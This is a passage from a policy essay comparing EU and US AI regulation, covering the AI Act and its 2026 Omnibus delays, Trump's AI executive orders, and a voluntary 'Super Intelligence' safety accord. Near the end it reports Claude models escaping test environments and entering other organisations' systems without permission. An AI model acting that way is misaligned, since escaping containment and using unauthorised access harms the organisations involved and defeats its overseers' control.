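The clearest conflict within the United States is over who may regulate AI. Trump signed an order in December 2025 that allows the attorney general to sue states whose AI laws are too burdensome, or to withhold federal money from them, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025). California governor Gavin Newsom called the policy a "con". The dispute does not follow party lines. The German Marshall Fund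 found after the May visit that many federal lawmakers wanted to override state laws, while many state lawmakers in both parties wanted to keep their powers. A Utah Republican like Fiefia may agree more with a Virginia Democrat on this question than with the White House.

The law firm William Fry argues in *The executive order that proved Brussels right?* that Trump's order shows Washington coming round to Europe's view that AI governance requires centralisation. The order and the AI Act do share one purpose, which is to spare companies from having to follow many different sets of rules. But a single set of rules can be strict or lenient. The EU unified its market by writing detailed duties, whereas Trump's order seeks to clear away state duties before Congress has written any federal ones.

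The fight over state laws also led some critics to reject the word "deregulation". Nelson (2026), who had earlier drawn the contrast herself, now thinks it is misleading to call Trump's policy deregulatory. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, published in January 2026, she called it one of the most interventionist approaches to technology in a generation. Besides attacking state laws, she wrote, the administration was shaping AI by investing in private companies, controlling immigration and directing research money, with much of it at the executive's discretion.

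*The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026), a brief for the research institute Data & Society, also treats Trump's AI policy as industrial policy, meaning government support for a chosen industry. Chen grants that the administration has weakened environmental protections to get data centres built and has tried to block state rules, but he thinks this is only part of its AI policy. In a Guardian article summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025), Maroussia Lévesque and Sacha Alanoca argue that the Biden and Trump administrations both heavily shaped AI systems, each in its own way.

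These arguments are good evidence against the claim that America leaves AI alone, but weaker evidence against the claim that it puts innovation first. A government can intervene constantly to speed an industry up, for example by taking a stake in a chip company, without making chatbots any safer.

### One administration against the next

Another divide is between American presidents. Under Biden, several observers thought that Brussels and Washington were converging. Jelinek, in *AI governance*, saw both moving towards risk-based regulation, despite stark differences. Chhangani and Kumar, in a 2025 Atlantic Council brief, called American strategy "reactive and temperamental". They wrote that successive administrations had changed course on risk and safety, open-source models and export controls, and that the Trump administration had lifted its own controls on the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips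 to China.

Swings in American policy are as much of a difficulty for Europeans as any particular policy. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Calcara and Meyers (2026) list the unpredictability of American policy among the main barriers to working together on AI. They also cite European countries' positions on China and Washington's limited willingness to adjust its priorities to suit Europe.

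European companies that rely on the current arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States have to watch American presidential politics as well as their own regulators. The arrangement, which replaced the two that the Court of Justice struck down, relies on American oversight bodies. In January 2025, Trump removed three members of one of them, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. A court ordered two of the three reinstated, an appeals court suspended that order, and by June 2026 the dispute had reached the Supreme Court.

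Engler found another sign that practice changed less than speeches did from one president to the next. The first Trump administration had required federal agencies to plan how they would regulate AI. By December 2022, nearly two years into Biden's term, Stanford researchers found that only five of 41 major agencies had produced a plan, and only the health department's was thorough. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, a critical account from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, also dates the start of the turn to competitiveness to late in Biden's term. In October 2024, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was presenting the government as helping AI companies in a race with China.

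Policy can also change without a change of government. Von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed loosening the law in 2025. Drawing the divide between American administrations therefore cannot explain the Commission's shift.

### Elites against the public

Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, thinks the important gap is between elites and everyone else. His survey found that Germans and Americans held broadly similar views about AI in the military and in policing. If the two publics agree, public opinion cannot explain why the policies differ. He suggested instead that enthusiasm in Washington comes from industry, and that officials in Brussels and Berlin are more comfortable regulating to protect established European businesses.

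The last suggestion contradicts the slogan's picture of Europe, because it implies that the rules exist to protect companies more than citizens. But established European businesses have not acted as if the rules protect them. In July 2025, dozens of large companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act. Jungherr's explanation would be more plausible for laws meant to limit the power of large online platforms, most of which are American.

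It is also unclear whether elites overestimate or underestimate public resistance. Jungherr warned that politicians and journalists can exaggerate it, especially when a technology is new. The German Marshall Fund described something like the reverse in the United States. Polls showed that most Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed data centres in their area, and legislators had proposed moratoriums in 14 states and more than 100 localities, while the White House was trying to speed up construction. Both findings may be right, since a person can accept AI in policing and still not want a data centre nearby. But they mean that "elites against the public" covers several separate disputes, each with its own sides.

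### Who depends on whom

The last alternative is to draw the divide by ownership. Europe mostly buys the AI it regulates from American companies, while the United States mostly produces its own. Europe's apparent caution might then be the ordinary wariness of a customer with few other suppliers.

Recent European policy fits this account quite well. On 3 June 2026, the Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package of four measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology. One of them, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort providers into four levels of sovereignty, and American companies could compete only in the lower two. In May, Germany's domestic intelligence agency reportedly chose software from the French company ChapsVision over that of the American company Palantir. Some of Palantir's German critics cite fundamental rights, but others worry about control,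 a concern that even a perfect safety record would not resolve.

Dunne and Jungherr disagreed about whether Europe can end its dependence on American technology. Jungherr was doubtful because Europe's economy and security depend on that technology, and Washington has shown that it will use this as leverage. He added that such pressure tends to backfire, since it drives customers to look for other suppliers. He recommended managing the dependence, which is mutual because America needs European talent. Dunne thought the package was meant to buy time rather than shut others out, and noted that it is still open to American partners at its lower levels.

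Dependence may partly explain why Europe regulates. Rangone reports an argument that the Commission regulates partly because it lacks the money for large-scale investment, and uses rules in place of an industrial strategy. The AI Now Institute has described European digital rules as a rare source of leverage in the trade conflict with Washington.

Europe's wish to depend less on American suppliers explains its policies on cloud computing and government purchasing better than it explains the AI Act. The EU's planned duties on hiring software would apply equally to a developer in Stuttgart and one in San Francisco, so they seem poorly suited to reducing that dependence. Dependence and safety are also hard to separate in practice. A hospital that cannot inspect its supplier's model, or easily switch to another, has more reason to want a legal guarantee that the model is safe.

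### A statute beside a speech

Some critics think the contrast between a safety-first Europe and an innovation-first America rests on a faulty comparison. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which proposes a way to classify AI rules, makes a general version of this argument. It argues that governments and commentators use "AI regulation" for things that differ in kind, and that this misleads the public and can give people a false sense of safety. The AI Act and an American executive order can both be called AI regulation, although an order mainly instructs officials.

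Popular versions of the contrast are even less precise, because they often compare a law, the AI Act, with a speech, the one Vance gave in Paris. The gap between the two sides' speeches is smaller, since von der Leyen's own Paris speech was about competitiveness. The AI Act's closest American counterparts are state laws, which usually impose fewer duties and smaller fines but do bind companies. In practice, neither side yet requires a conformity assessment for hiring software.

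The criticism is fair but limited. The United States has no general federal AI statute comparable to the European one, and that is a substantial fact about American policy, but it does not mean that the country has no law governing AI.

### Who gains from the slogan

Critics also argue that people keep repeating the slogan because it is useful. The AI Now Institute's main example is OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, the company was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on developers of the largest models. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill could harm the state's "innovation economy", and he vetoed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. That position is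 consistent, but Congress had shown little sign of passing any.

*A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the subcommittee's hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They told stories about past and future technology that supported the forms of governance they preferred, and they dismissed the alternatives as anything from infeasible to "anti-American". Describing other countries' rules as foreign to the national character lets witnesses reject them without explaining what is wrong with them. Leach studied only one subcommittee, though, and hearings show which arguments witnesses used, not whether those arguments changed a senator's vote.

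Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to win a technological race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that this belief makes economic sense only if regulation imposes crippling costs, and that people who repeat it tend to assume this without showing it.

European officials use the same reasoning. According to the Carnegie Endowment, EU institutions presented their turn towards deregulation as essential for keeping up with American and Chinese companies. The slogan of a safety-first Europe and an innovation-first America can also serve European pride, because it lets politicians present a law as world leadership when European companies are not leading. It gives AI companies an argument against state bills, the Trump administration an argument against Brussels, and the Commission an argument for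 revising its own laws.

A claim can be true even if it is useful to powerful people. Pharmaceutical companies gain from the claim that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. AI Now, which campaigns for stronger regulation, has its own reasons to treat the opposing argument as propaganda. Evidence of motive is a reason to check the slogan's claims about costs and benefits with particular care, but it doesn't show that they are false.

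### What trading partners and companies face

Defenders of the contrast can fairly reply to much of this that foreign governments deal with the US federal government, not the states. Only the federal government can impose tariffs, sign trade agreements or restrict chip exports, and American officials have used tariff threats and diplomatic pressure to try to change EU laws that affect American technology companies. Comparing the EU with the federal government is therefore a fair way to describe the relationship, even if some states disagree with the president.

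The reply also applies to companies. Because the AI Act has the worldwide reach that Nagrath objects to, a developer in Boston has to meet its requirements to sell in Europe, even if Senator Moore is sympathetic. A fair comparison that includes California's laws on the American side should also include national laws on the European side, such as the AI law that Italy passed in September 2025.

The reply is much stronger for governments than for companies, however. A French firm that offers a companion chatbot to Californians has to obey California's law even if the president opposes it, and would be unwise to plan its product around Vance's speech. Trump signed an order to check what it called "the most onerous and excessive laws emerging from the States", which he would have had little reason to do if those laws did not bind anyone.

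## What the EU AI Act binds, exempts and postpones

The AI Act is the best test of whether Europe puts safety first, as state laws are of whether America leaves AI alone. It exempts military uses and places heavy duties on a small part of AI, light ones on some of the rest and almost none on most of it, though admirers and critics alike tend to describe it as strict control of AI as a whole. In 2026, EU lawmakers also postponed the heaviest duties shortly before they were due to apply.

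### From banned uses to spam filters

The Act classifies AI mainly by how people use it. It originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, reading employees' emotions, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, and predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a personality profile. Police also may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned tools that generate child abuse images, or sexual images of real people without their consent.

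The Act treats two kinds of AI system as high-risk. The first is software for sensitive uses listed in an annex, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. This AI counts as high-risk if existing law requires an outside body to check the product and the AI either performs a safety function in it or is itself the product.

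The transparency duties are much lighter. Companies must make clear to people when they are talking to a machine, and developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so software can recognise it as artificial. Developers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties, which depend on the model rather than its use. Most other AI, such as that used in spam filters, video games and stock forecasting, carries no specific duties beyond a mild requirement that companies help their staff understand AI, though privacy and consumer law still apply.

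Official estimates of how much AI falls in each layer are limited. The Commission's impact assessment for the 2021 proposal expected only about 10 percent of AI systems to be high-risk, according to Axel Voss's *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022). Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, doubted the figure because the draft defined the category so broadly. A study by appliedAI, a German institute that helps companies adopt AI, gave him some support. The study, *AI Act* (2023), classified 106 business systems under the drafts then in negotiation and found that 18 percent were high-risk, 42 percent were not and 40 percent were unclear. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

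Both figures predate the final text, under which a developer can conclude that a system with only a minor part in a decision is not high-risk. For the rest, the Commission says only that the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU pose minimal risk or none. The layers also overlap, since a hiring chatbot built on a general-purpose model can fall into three at once. A count of systems is a poor guide to how many people they affect, because a handful of hiring tools may sort millions of applicants. Still, even at the top of the appliedAI range, a large part of business AI would fall outside the Act's main requirements.

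### A law for the single market

The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU pass laws to improve its single market. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats the aims in Article 1 of the Act, including a working internal market and the protection of fundamental rights, and lists support for innovation last.

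The Act's legal basis is weaker evidence of its priorities than it seems. The EU has no general power to legislate for safety or rights, so lawmakers who want to protect people often have to present their law as a market measure. The market purpose must be real, so in 2000 the Court of Justice struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to remove barriers to trade. Article 114 also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when its proposals concern health, safety or consumers. A lawmaker who cared only about safety would probably have used the same article.

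The options the Commission rejected are better evidence. Before proposing the Act in 2021, it considered a voluntary EU label for trustworthy AI and a sector-by-sector approach much like the American one. It objected to the second option partly because different laws might define AI differently, leaving companies less certain of their obligations. The Commission was worried about safety, but concern about the market also pushed it towards a single comprehensive law.

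The Act includes a chapter on innovation. Every EU country must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox. The AI Omnibus adds an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office, gives smaller companies priority access to it, and lets more developers test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox.

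Officials have slightly changed the order in which they list these aims. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that became the AI Omnibus, described the Act's purpose as "to promote innovation and the uptake of AI" while ensuring protection, which puts innovation first instead of last. The Commission, which had also proposed the AI Act, hoped that Europe could "pursue an AI-first approach safely", a phrase that fits badly with the idea of a safety-first Europe.

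### What the Act leaves out

The largest exemption covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, including by private suppliers as well as armies and intelligence services. If a company sells a surveillance system to an intelligence agency, the Act does not apply, but if the police use the same system in ordinary criminal investigations, it does. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so lawmakers had limited room to do otherwise. The Act therefore contains almost nothing about AI safety in the sense of control over weapons and spying.

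The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing and development before a product goes on sale, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The line between exempt and covered work is hard to draw in medicine, where a laboratory's research tool can end up in a commercial product. The European Commission says companies asked for guidance on early drug research and on the development of medical devices.

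The Act only partly exempts open-source AI. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they fall under the bans, the high-risk rules or the transparency duties. Developers who release a general-purpose model openly can skip some of the documentation, but not if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Suppliers to the builder of a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the builder, but those who publish free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

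The Act also mostly does not apply directly to AI in cars, aircraft and trains, because those industries have their own safety regulators. EU officials are to write equivalent requirements into their laws over time. In 2026 lawmakers moved factory machinery into the same group. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Whether assembly-line workers lose any protection depends on those requirements, which the Commission has yet to write.

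Finally, the Act mostly exempts older systems. If a system is already on sale when the high-risk rules start, they will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified and widened this exemption, so a company that lawfully sells a single unit before the deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could keep using unchanged hiring software indefinitely. Each month of delay allows more software onto the market under this exemption. The exemption will matter less if developers redesign their products often, as many AI developers do.

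### How the AI Omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the proposal would make their start date depend on when the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other help with compliance was available. Companies with listed uses would then have six months to comply, and companies with AI in regulated products would have twelve. Even without standards, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

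The Council and two European Parliament committees accepted the delay but replaced the floating start date with fixed dates. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and the internal market and civil liberties committees agreed theirs on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. Both chose the latest start dates the Commission's proposal allowed, so companies would know when the rules began but would get the longest possible delay under that proposal even if the standards arrived early.

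According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the full Parliament backed its committees later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiations with the Council then broke down in an overnight session in late April, which briefly left the August 2026 deadline in place (PPC Land, 2026). One dispute concerned the machinery exemption, a late amendment that long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German workplace-safety body KAN.

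Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The dates are now as follows.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
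| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on sexual deepfake tools and AI child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules, listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Besides moving dates, lawmakers loosened several rules. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Some benefits for small firms, such as simpler paperwork, now extend to somewhat larger companies. AI that merely assists users or makes a machine more efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that saves electricity by adjusting a lift's speed would therefore not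 count, unless a fault could make the lift drop. The Commission can also waive individual requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

The Commission had wanted to drop the duty to register systems that developers judge exempt from the high-risk rules, but lawmakers restored it in a shorter form. They also put back a strict limit on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, to check systems for bias. The AI Office gained sole supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems built by the same corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch (2026), companies got less relief than expected, apart from the delay.

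### Late standards, or a retreat

Officials mainly blamed late preparation for the delay. The European Parliament and Council said that the standards were not ready, nor were many of the national authorities and outside bodies that would check compliance, so keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without good reason. This is believable, because without a finished standard a company has to work out for itself what an "appropriate level of accuracy" means and hope that the regulator agrees. Groups representing small and large businesses both asked for no duties before the standards existed.

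The delay to the sandboxes also supports the official account. Companies like the sandboxes more than any other part of the Act, yet lawmakers postponed their deadline by a year too, which a government trying only to please industry would have had no reason to do. But the official account does not reflect well on European regulation. The Commission and the national governments had been slow to issue guidance and appoint authorities, so they were partly excusing their own lateness.

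Late standards cannot explain every change, however, such as the weaker staff-training duty or the removal of machinery from the Act. Officials also did not always describe the law as a repair. The Commission announced the May deal under the headline *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, which went on to mention a ban on "nudification" apps. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final approval, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The release traced the law to the Draghi report and to a 2024 call by EU leaders for a "simplification revolution".

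Critics saw the changes as a retreat, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, collected their views. The consumer organisation BEUC said that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". The trade publication CIO Dive wrote that the move echoed the Trump administration's efforts to reduce regulation. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against seeing the law as a broad pause. Much of the harshest criticism concerned the November proposal, and lawmakers later undid some of the parts that critics most disliked.

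The critics have a stronger case about how the Commission prepared the law. It did no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". Yet within four months the Parliament and the Council had considered both fixed and floating dates and chosen differently from the Commission. Another option was to start the rules on time and suspend the fines until the standards were ready. Niestadt noted that the EU's own guidelines call for an impact assessment whenever the Commission has a choice between policies.

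The Commission estimated the savings at up to €429.5 million a year, according to Niestadt. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from relieving companies of the staff-training duty, and the delay accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. The training figure is probably now too high, because lawmakers kept a weaker form of the duty. Nobody made a comparable estimate of what people might lose if an unchecked system wrongly refused them a job or a loan. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called such estimates one-sided and warned that other effects could outweigh the savings.

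### The liability law that Europe dropped

The Commission's decision to abandon the AI Liability Directive is stronger evidence of a retreat, because late standards had nothing to do with it. Under the directive, proposed in 2022, courts hearing claims over harm from AI could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful result. This would have helped claimants who cannot see inside the software.

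The Commission announced the withdrawal in a work programme dated 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris. The shared date is weak evidence of American pressure, since such programmes take months to prepare and national governments had already been resisting the directive. When the Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, cited this resistance, "a big reluctance by the Council", as the reason for the withdrawal. He added that the AI Act and a revised directive on product liability already covered some of the same issues (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

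They leave a gap, though. The revised product directive, which governments must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of fault. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims. The gap matters more because the Commission left out a right to redress that Parliament had asked for, partly because it expected a separate liability law to provide one.

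In 2026, members of the Parliament called for the directive to be revived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked why AI companies should escape the liability that a maker of exploding phone chargers would face. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who helped steer the AI Omnibus through the Parliament, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. But conservatives were divided too. Voss, who in 2022 had worried that the AI Act would burden too many systems, now proposed an international inspection regime with compulsory testing before sale and liability rules.

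The episode complicates the usual comparison with America. If the American system deals with harm from AI through lawsuits, the directive would have added that protection to Europe's own rules, and European governments were the main obstacle to it. Europeans can still sue under older laws, but without the directive's help in proving a case.

### Public money for AI

Europe is also trying to build an AI industry. The €200 billion investment goal von der Leyen announced at the Paris summit included €20 billion for four "AI gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each for training large models. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 raised the number of gigafactories to as many as five and set a target of at least tripling Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan is to use public funds to attract private investors, so only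 part of the €20 billion would be public money.

The industrial plan and the looser rules are parts of the same policy. The AI Continent plan promised an "innovation-friendly" application of the AI Act, and the European Commission cited that promise when it proposed the AI Omnibus. The subsidies show that Europe wants to produce AI as well as regulate it, but they do not by themselves show that it cares less about safety, since a government can both fund a laboratory and inspect it.

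The Technological Sovereignty Package of June 2026 pursues control, a third aim beside safety and innovation. The top levels of sovereignty in its proposed cloud law "ask for a European hand", as Gundani-Charumbira put it, so a safe and innovative data centre could fall short of them because its owner is based in the United States. The proposal is not yet law.

Simplifying the rules can conflict with European control over technology. The Jacques Delors Centre argued that where foreign companies dominate a market, looser rules risk entrenching them. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, welcomed the AI Omnibus but said simplification alone would not end Europe's dependence on foreign technology. It asked for public buyers to favour European suppliers. Postponing a duty saves money for an American company with a large European market share as well as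 for a small German rival, and the American company probably saves more in total.

### A new timetable or new priorities?

Europe changed its timetable, and the exemption for older systems will make part of the delay permanent. It did much less to reduce the burden on companies. Even the full €429.5 million in savings that the Commission estimated is only about 1 percent of the €37.5 billion that, according to PPC Land, the EU aims to cut from companies' administrative costs. The requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight remain much as lawmakers wrote them in 2024. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, likewise found that the proposal altered the timing of those duties but not their content.

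It is harder to tell whether the aims changed. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says that the amendments would not touch the rules' "underlying objectives". That is true of the text, because innovation and the single market were among the objectives from the beginning. But lawmakers changed the weight they gave these two objectives when they conflicted with protection. They sided with companies on the delay, older systems and liability, but against them on registration, and they imposed a new ban with a deadline less than five months after the law entered into force. The registration decision and the ban suggest that lawmakers had not given up on safety, but they did not always put it first, since they let unchecked hiring software stay on sale permanently.

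The votes suggest that the balance is contested inside Europe. Between March and June, support in the Parliament fell from 569 votes to 423, and abstentions rose from 23 to 174. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) traced some of the division to French members. The hard-right Patriots for Europe group refused to support the compromise, while French centrists and Socialists largely abstained. These groups had different reasons, so the number of abstentions doesn't show how many members wanted stricter rules.

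The Commission calls the AI Omnibus a first step and is now reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws on competitiveness. More amendments are possible before its term ends in 2029. The standards bodies have until December 2027 to finish the standards. If they are late again, companies will have a good argument for another postponement, which would require a new law.

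## What Washington has ordered, asked for and tried to override

The European Union put its AI policy into one long statute, and what lawmakers kept and postponed shows their priorities. The US federal government has no such statute, so its priorities have to be inferred from presidential orders, requests to companies and attempts to stop the states from regulating AI. "Innovation-first" fits the language of nearly everything President Trump has signed on AI since January 2025. It fits 2026 less well, because models that could break into computer systems led some of his officials to want to see new ones before anyone else did.

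### From "peril" to "dominance"

In his 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, President Biden wrote that AI held potential "for both promise and peril". He listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security among the harms of irresponsible use. The order also directed agencies to promote innovation, competition and American leadership, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies.

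The compulsory part of Biden's executive order on AI reached very few companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. They also had to share the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release the model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never finished it.

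Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and signed a replacement three days later. The new order's policy sentence, reprinted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, commits the country to "global artificial intelligence dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump said he had ended his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is a strong description, since the revoked order's main demand on companies was that a handful of them submit reports.

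The AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed the same line. Its three parts covered faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad, and it called for agencies to find and remove burdensome regulations. But it also asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to examine frontier models for national-security risks, and recommended that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The administration thus kept some of the concern with catastrophic risk, but treated it as a security issue.

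### Ninety days, then thirty

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected partners. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the alarm that followed. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Such licensing would have been stricter than anything the AI Act requires of general-purpose models.

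The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May with the heads of technology companies present, but called it off at the last minute. Trump said the order could have hurt American competitiveness. A leaked draft gave the government 90 days of access to new models. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes the 90 days as a requirement, but CSIS compared the leaked draft with the final order and found that both were voluntary. If CSIS is right, the industry objected to a voluntary request.

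According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, David Sacks secured a 30-day period and a voluntary scheme in the revised order, while others pushed for a mandatory one. Sacks had left his post as the White House's AI czar but still advised Trump. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also wanted a clause ruling out licences. WIRED reported that senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework forever, and he signed on 2 June.

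Under the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. It may also help choose the "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that will get the model early and can use it to find their own weak points.

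The 30-day period in the order comes before a model's release to other trusted partners, which may happen well before its public release. News reports mostly described it as a wait before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer as little as a weekend. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or advance clearance for AI models.

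Its compulsory parts bind the government. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their networks, the Treasury had to set up a clearing house for software flaws, and the attorney general had to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

CSIS doubted that the order would change what developers do, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. He was partly right, since both presidents wanted early information about powerful models, but Biden ordered companies to provide it and Trump invited them to.

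Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. On 3 August, one of them confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The scheme was still unpublished in September. There is good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since they might help attackers. There seems to be less reason to keep the terms of the agreement secret, and without them outsiders cannot tell what companies have agreed to or whether any have refused.

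### What six companies signed

By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, identified the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests, did not sign.

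The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
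- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks and listed companies check their finances in much the same way, but financial auditors work to accounting standards that others have written, and AI has few such standards. Under the accord, an auditor mainly judges whether a company's own controls work, so a company with modest controls could pass more easily than one with ambitious controls. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might eventually fill that gap.

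The accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves open turning the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalising self-regulation. Trump likened it to a constitution and praised the companies' "self-policing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start", and Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

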